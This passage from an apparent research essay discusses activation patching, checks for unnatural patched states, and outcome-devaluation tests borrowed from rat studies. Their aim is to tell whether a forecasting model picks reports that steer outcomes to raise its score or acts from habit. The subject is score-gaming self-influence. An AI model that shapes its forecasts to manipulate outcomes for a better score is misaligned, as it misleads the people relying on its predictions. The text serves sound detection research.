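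Grant and colleagues used this kind of comparison as a training target. While searching for the directions to swap, they penalised patched activations for differing from the average of natural activations with the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut a measure of the difference from 0.032 to 0.007, and swaps succeeded more than 99% of the time with either method. Directions that produced smaller differences also worked better on classes that the search had not used. They caution that a smaller difference makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

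*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates a simpler check. It records the mean and spread of natural activations and measures each patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from the natural ones. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where natural activations vary less. By default, the library flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch's effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and pernicious otherwise.

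The experimenter should apply that label carefully, because a patch that worked for the right reason would also have a large effect. Unless she rescales the distance measure, a threshold of 2 would be far too low in a space with thousands of dimensions, because the squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary activations averages about the number of dimensions. She would do better to set the threshold using held-out natural activations.

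### When a patch does nothing

If the patch leaves the forecast at 0.6, the model may not use the representation, or it may have another copy of it. The model could encode the reaction at the word "depositors", at the end of the sentence, and in its written reasoning. Changing one copy would then have little effect. Okcu and colleagues, for example, left most of the model's earlier reasoning in place when they edited its last few tokens.

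The experimenter can look for other copies by patching more of the activations. If swapping all the activations at every token of the description changes the forecast, but swapping only the chosen directions doesn't, the model uses information outside those directions. She can then gradually narrow the patch to locate that information. Copies can also interact, so that two patches have an effect together although neither has one alone. There may be too many combinations to test them all.

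The probe may also have found the wrong directions. It might have picked up a by-product of s that no later layer uses, or the network might encode s along a curve that a straight direction fits badly. A more flexible method could follow the curve, but its success might reflect that flexibility more than how the network works. Grant and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues, who argued that under certain assumptions a sufficiently powerful non-linear method can match a network to any hypothesis about how it works.

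Two comparisons would make a null result more informative. The first is to patch the baseline using the same procedure. When s = 0.2, all three predictors give a higher forecast for a baseline of 0.4 than for one of 0.3, so patching in the higher baseline should raise the forecast. If it doesn't, the procedure is too weak to support any conclusion about s. This comparison is unsuitable at s = 0.5, because a score-maximising predictor reports 1 for both baselines.

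She should also test the procedure on networks trained to give answers she has chosen. One could report 0.3 for every value of s, another 0.3/(1 − s), and a third the score-maximising report. The second and third must use information about s to produce their answers, so a good procedure should find that information. The first doesn't need s, although it may still contain decodable information about it. If the procedure can't distinguish these networks, she shouldn't trust it on a language model.

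### Do causally used features predict new behaviour?

The patching test would be more worthwhile if experimenters could use the features that pass it to learn how a model behaves in new situations. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking whether features that drive a model's answers predict its errors better than features that only correlate with correct answers.

The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B on five tasks. In one, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits, and in another, it chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence. After finding directions that carry the key steps of each task, they changed details that should not matter, such as the currency symbol or the language of the names. These changes made the model less accurate, and the researchers tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

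The best method tested, counterfactual simulation, copies the key step from the new prompt into several old prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the copied step leads the model to the matching answer each time, the model is probably still using its normal mechanism, and the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5.

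Ordinary probes did well on familiar prompts. On the price task, a probe on the last word of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. When the names were in another language, the probe's score on the name task fell from 0.822 to 0.607, while counterfactual simulation's went from 0.999 to 0.997. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered tasks and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

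Part of that advantage comes from the method rather than the features. A fairer comparison applies the same kind of probe to the causal features, which carry the key steps, and to the remaining background features. With names in another language, the causal features scored 0.806 and the background features 0.541. But on multiple-choice questions with added distractions, the scores were 0.694 and 0.698. Huang and colleagues had only a rough idea of how the model answers those questions, which cover many subjects and share little except their format.

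They also found early-layer features that strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes these features correctly whether or not its final answer is right. So a feature that changes the output when patched may still be a poor predictor of errors. None of the tasks involved forecasts that change outcomes, so applying the result to self-influence is an extrapolation.

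The experimenter could take the earlier check on hospital readmissions a step further by finding the directions for s using banks, then using what she reads from them to predict the model's readmission forecasts. If two sets of directions pass the patching test equally well on banks, she should put more trust in the set that still works on hospitals.

### A score-maximising habit

Suppose patching s moves a forecast from 1 to 0.333, as the formula predicts. The model then uses an estimate of its influence to produce the report with the best score, but it may not be choosing that report because of the score.

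The network could have learned each response separately during training. If it is often trained on strong reactions and a forecast of 1 scores best there, it can learn to forecast 1 whenever reactions are strong. It can likewise learn to forecast 0.333 for weak reactions if that scores best. After training, it would need only something like a table of reactions and reports, and would not have to compare possible forecasts or predict their scores. Training with the gradient running through the effect of the forecast, as in Hudson's experiments, could produce such a table, and so could the selection between learners that Krueger and colleagues studied.

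Psychologists who study animals face the same difficulty. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it expects food and wants it, or because the lever has come to trigger pressing. To tell these apart, psychologists use outcome devaluation. After training, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, away from the lever, and then checks whether the rat still presses. The rat should immediately press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on if it was pressing from habit.

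*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a careful version of this test. Rats that had learned two actions for two foods spent an hour with free access to one of the foods. They then had ten minutes to perform either action, but received no food for it. Otherwise, they could have learned during the test that one action was no longer worth performing. Afterwards, the researchers offered both foods to check that the rats had lost interest in the one they had eaten.

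A related test, contingency degradation, changes the link between the action and the food. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, the animal starts to receive the same food whether or not it acts, and an animal that tracks what its actions achieve then acts less often.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents, which they have not run. They would train identical copies of an agent for a short or a long time, then make a reward worthless, either by telling the agent or by changing the reward in a separate phase. The agent would then act without feedback. They argue that its behaviour alone would reveal little about the mechanism behind it, because many mechanisms can solve such a simple task, so they would also silence the pathway from cue to response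 where they can identify it.

### Devaluing the score

For a forecaster, the closest equivalent is to change the scoring rule without retraining. Suppose the experimenter adds 0.4 to the Brier loss whenever the bank fails, regardless of the forecast. This penalty does not change which forecast is most accurate, so the new rule is still proper, and a forecaster without influence should give the same forecast as before.

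With s = 0.5 and a baseline of 0.3, the expected loss without the fine was 0.3 − 0.1p. The fine adds 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.5p), which makes the total 0.42 + 0.1p. A forecaster that picks the report with the lowest expected loss should therefore switch from reporting 1 to reporting 0. A self-consistent predictor should still report 0.6.

She can also change the response function, as in contingency degradation. Suppose she trained a network only on banks with baselines of at least 0.3 and then tests it on one with a baseline of 0.2. With s = 0.5, the expected Brier loss becomes 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best report is again 0. This is because the bank is sound enough that its survival can be made more predictable than its failure.

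| Forecaster | Brier score, baseline 0.3 | Brier score plus fine, baseline 0.3 | Brier score, baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Self-consistent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Compares reports by expected score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports 1 from habit when reactions are strong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The experimenter should hide the outcomes and scores, keep the network's weights fixed and start a new conversation for each question, so that the model can't learn the new answer by trial and error. She also needs to check that the model can apply the new rule, which is the equivalent of offering the rats both foods. For example, she could show it two past forecasts with their outcomes and ask which did better under the new rule. If it can't tell, she can conclude very little from its failure to adapt.

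A small network that reads no text can't be told about a fine, so it would have to learn the fine for each outcome in a separate phase, without making any forecasts. If it learned the fines while forecasting, the experimenter might just be training a new habit. Even a language model that understands the new rule may ignore it, because its training rewarded the old one.

A forecast that stays at 1 after devaluation could come from a habit or from a goal that the experimenter did not devalue. A model that pursued the bank's failure for reasons unrelated to its score would report 1 in all three columns, despite the penalty on its score. To distinguish this model from one with a habit, the experimenter could reverse the response, so that the chance of failure is 0.8 − 0.5p and a higher forecast makes failure less likely. A model that pursued only failure would then report 0, while a model with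 a habit of answering strong reactions with 1 would still report 1.

Adams found that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after very long training, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies, actions didn't become habitual even after extensive training. An experimenter should therefore not assume that a heavily trained forecaster acts from habit, and could test copies saved at several stages of training.

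The two kinds of test can also give different results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes rats with brain lesions that still adapted when the food lost its value, but no longer adapted when their actions stopped affecting whether they got it. A forecaster might likewise adjust to a new scoring rule but not to a new response function, so one test can't replace the other.

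If a language model does jump from 1 to 0, the description of the fine may have prompted it to treat the question as a puzzle about scores, which it can solve from what it has read, whatever its forecasting training taught it. To control for this kind of explanation, Schulz and Scheuber suggest taking a copy of the model from before the training and describing the training to it in words. If that copy makes the same jump, the jump doesn't show that the training taught the model to choose forecasts for their scores.

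Patching helps here too. The experimenter could look for the model's representation of the fine and copy it from a run that mentions the fine into one that doesn't. The second run's prompt stays the same, so its wording can't explain the change if the forecast falls from 1 to 0 and the patch passes the checks for unnatural states. The model would have to be using the cost of an outcome to decide what to forecast, which is much closer to pursuit than a high forecast alone. A model trained on many scoring rules might still have learned a response to each, so the fine should be of a kind that was absent from its forecasting training.
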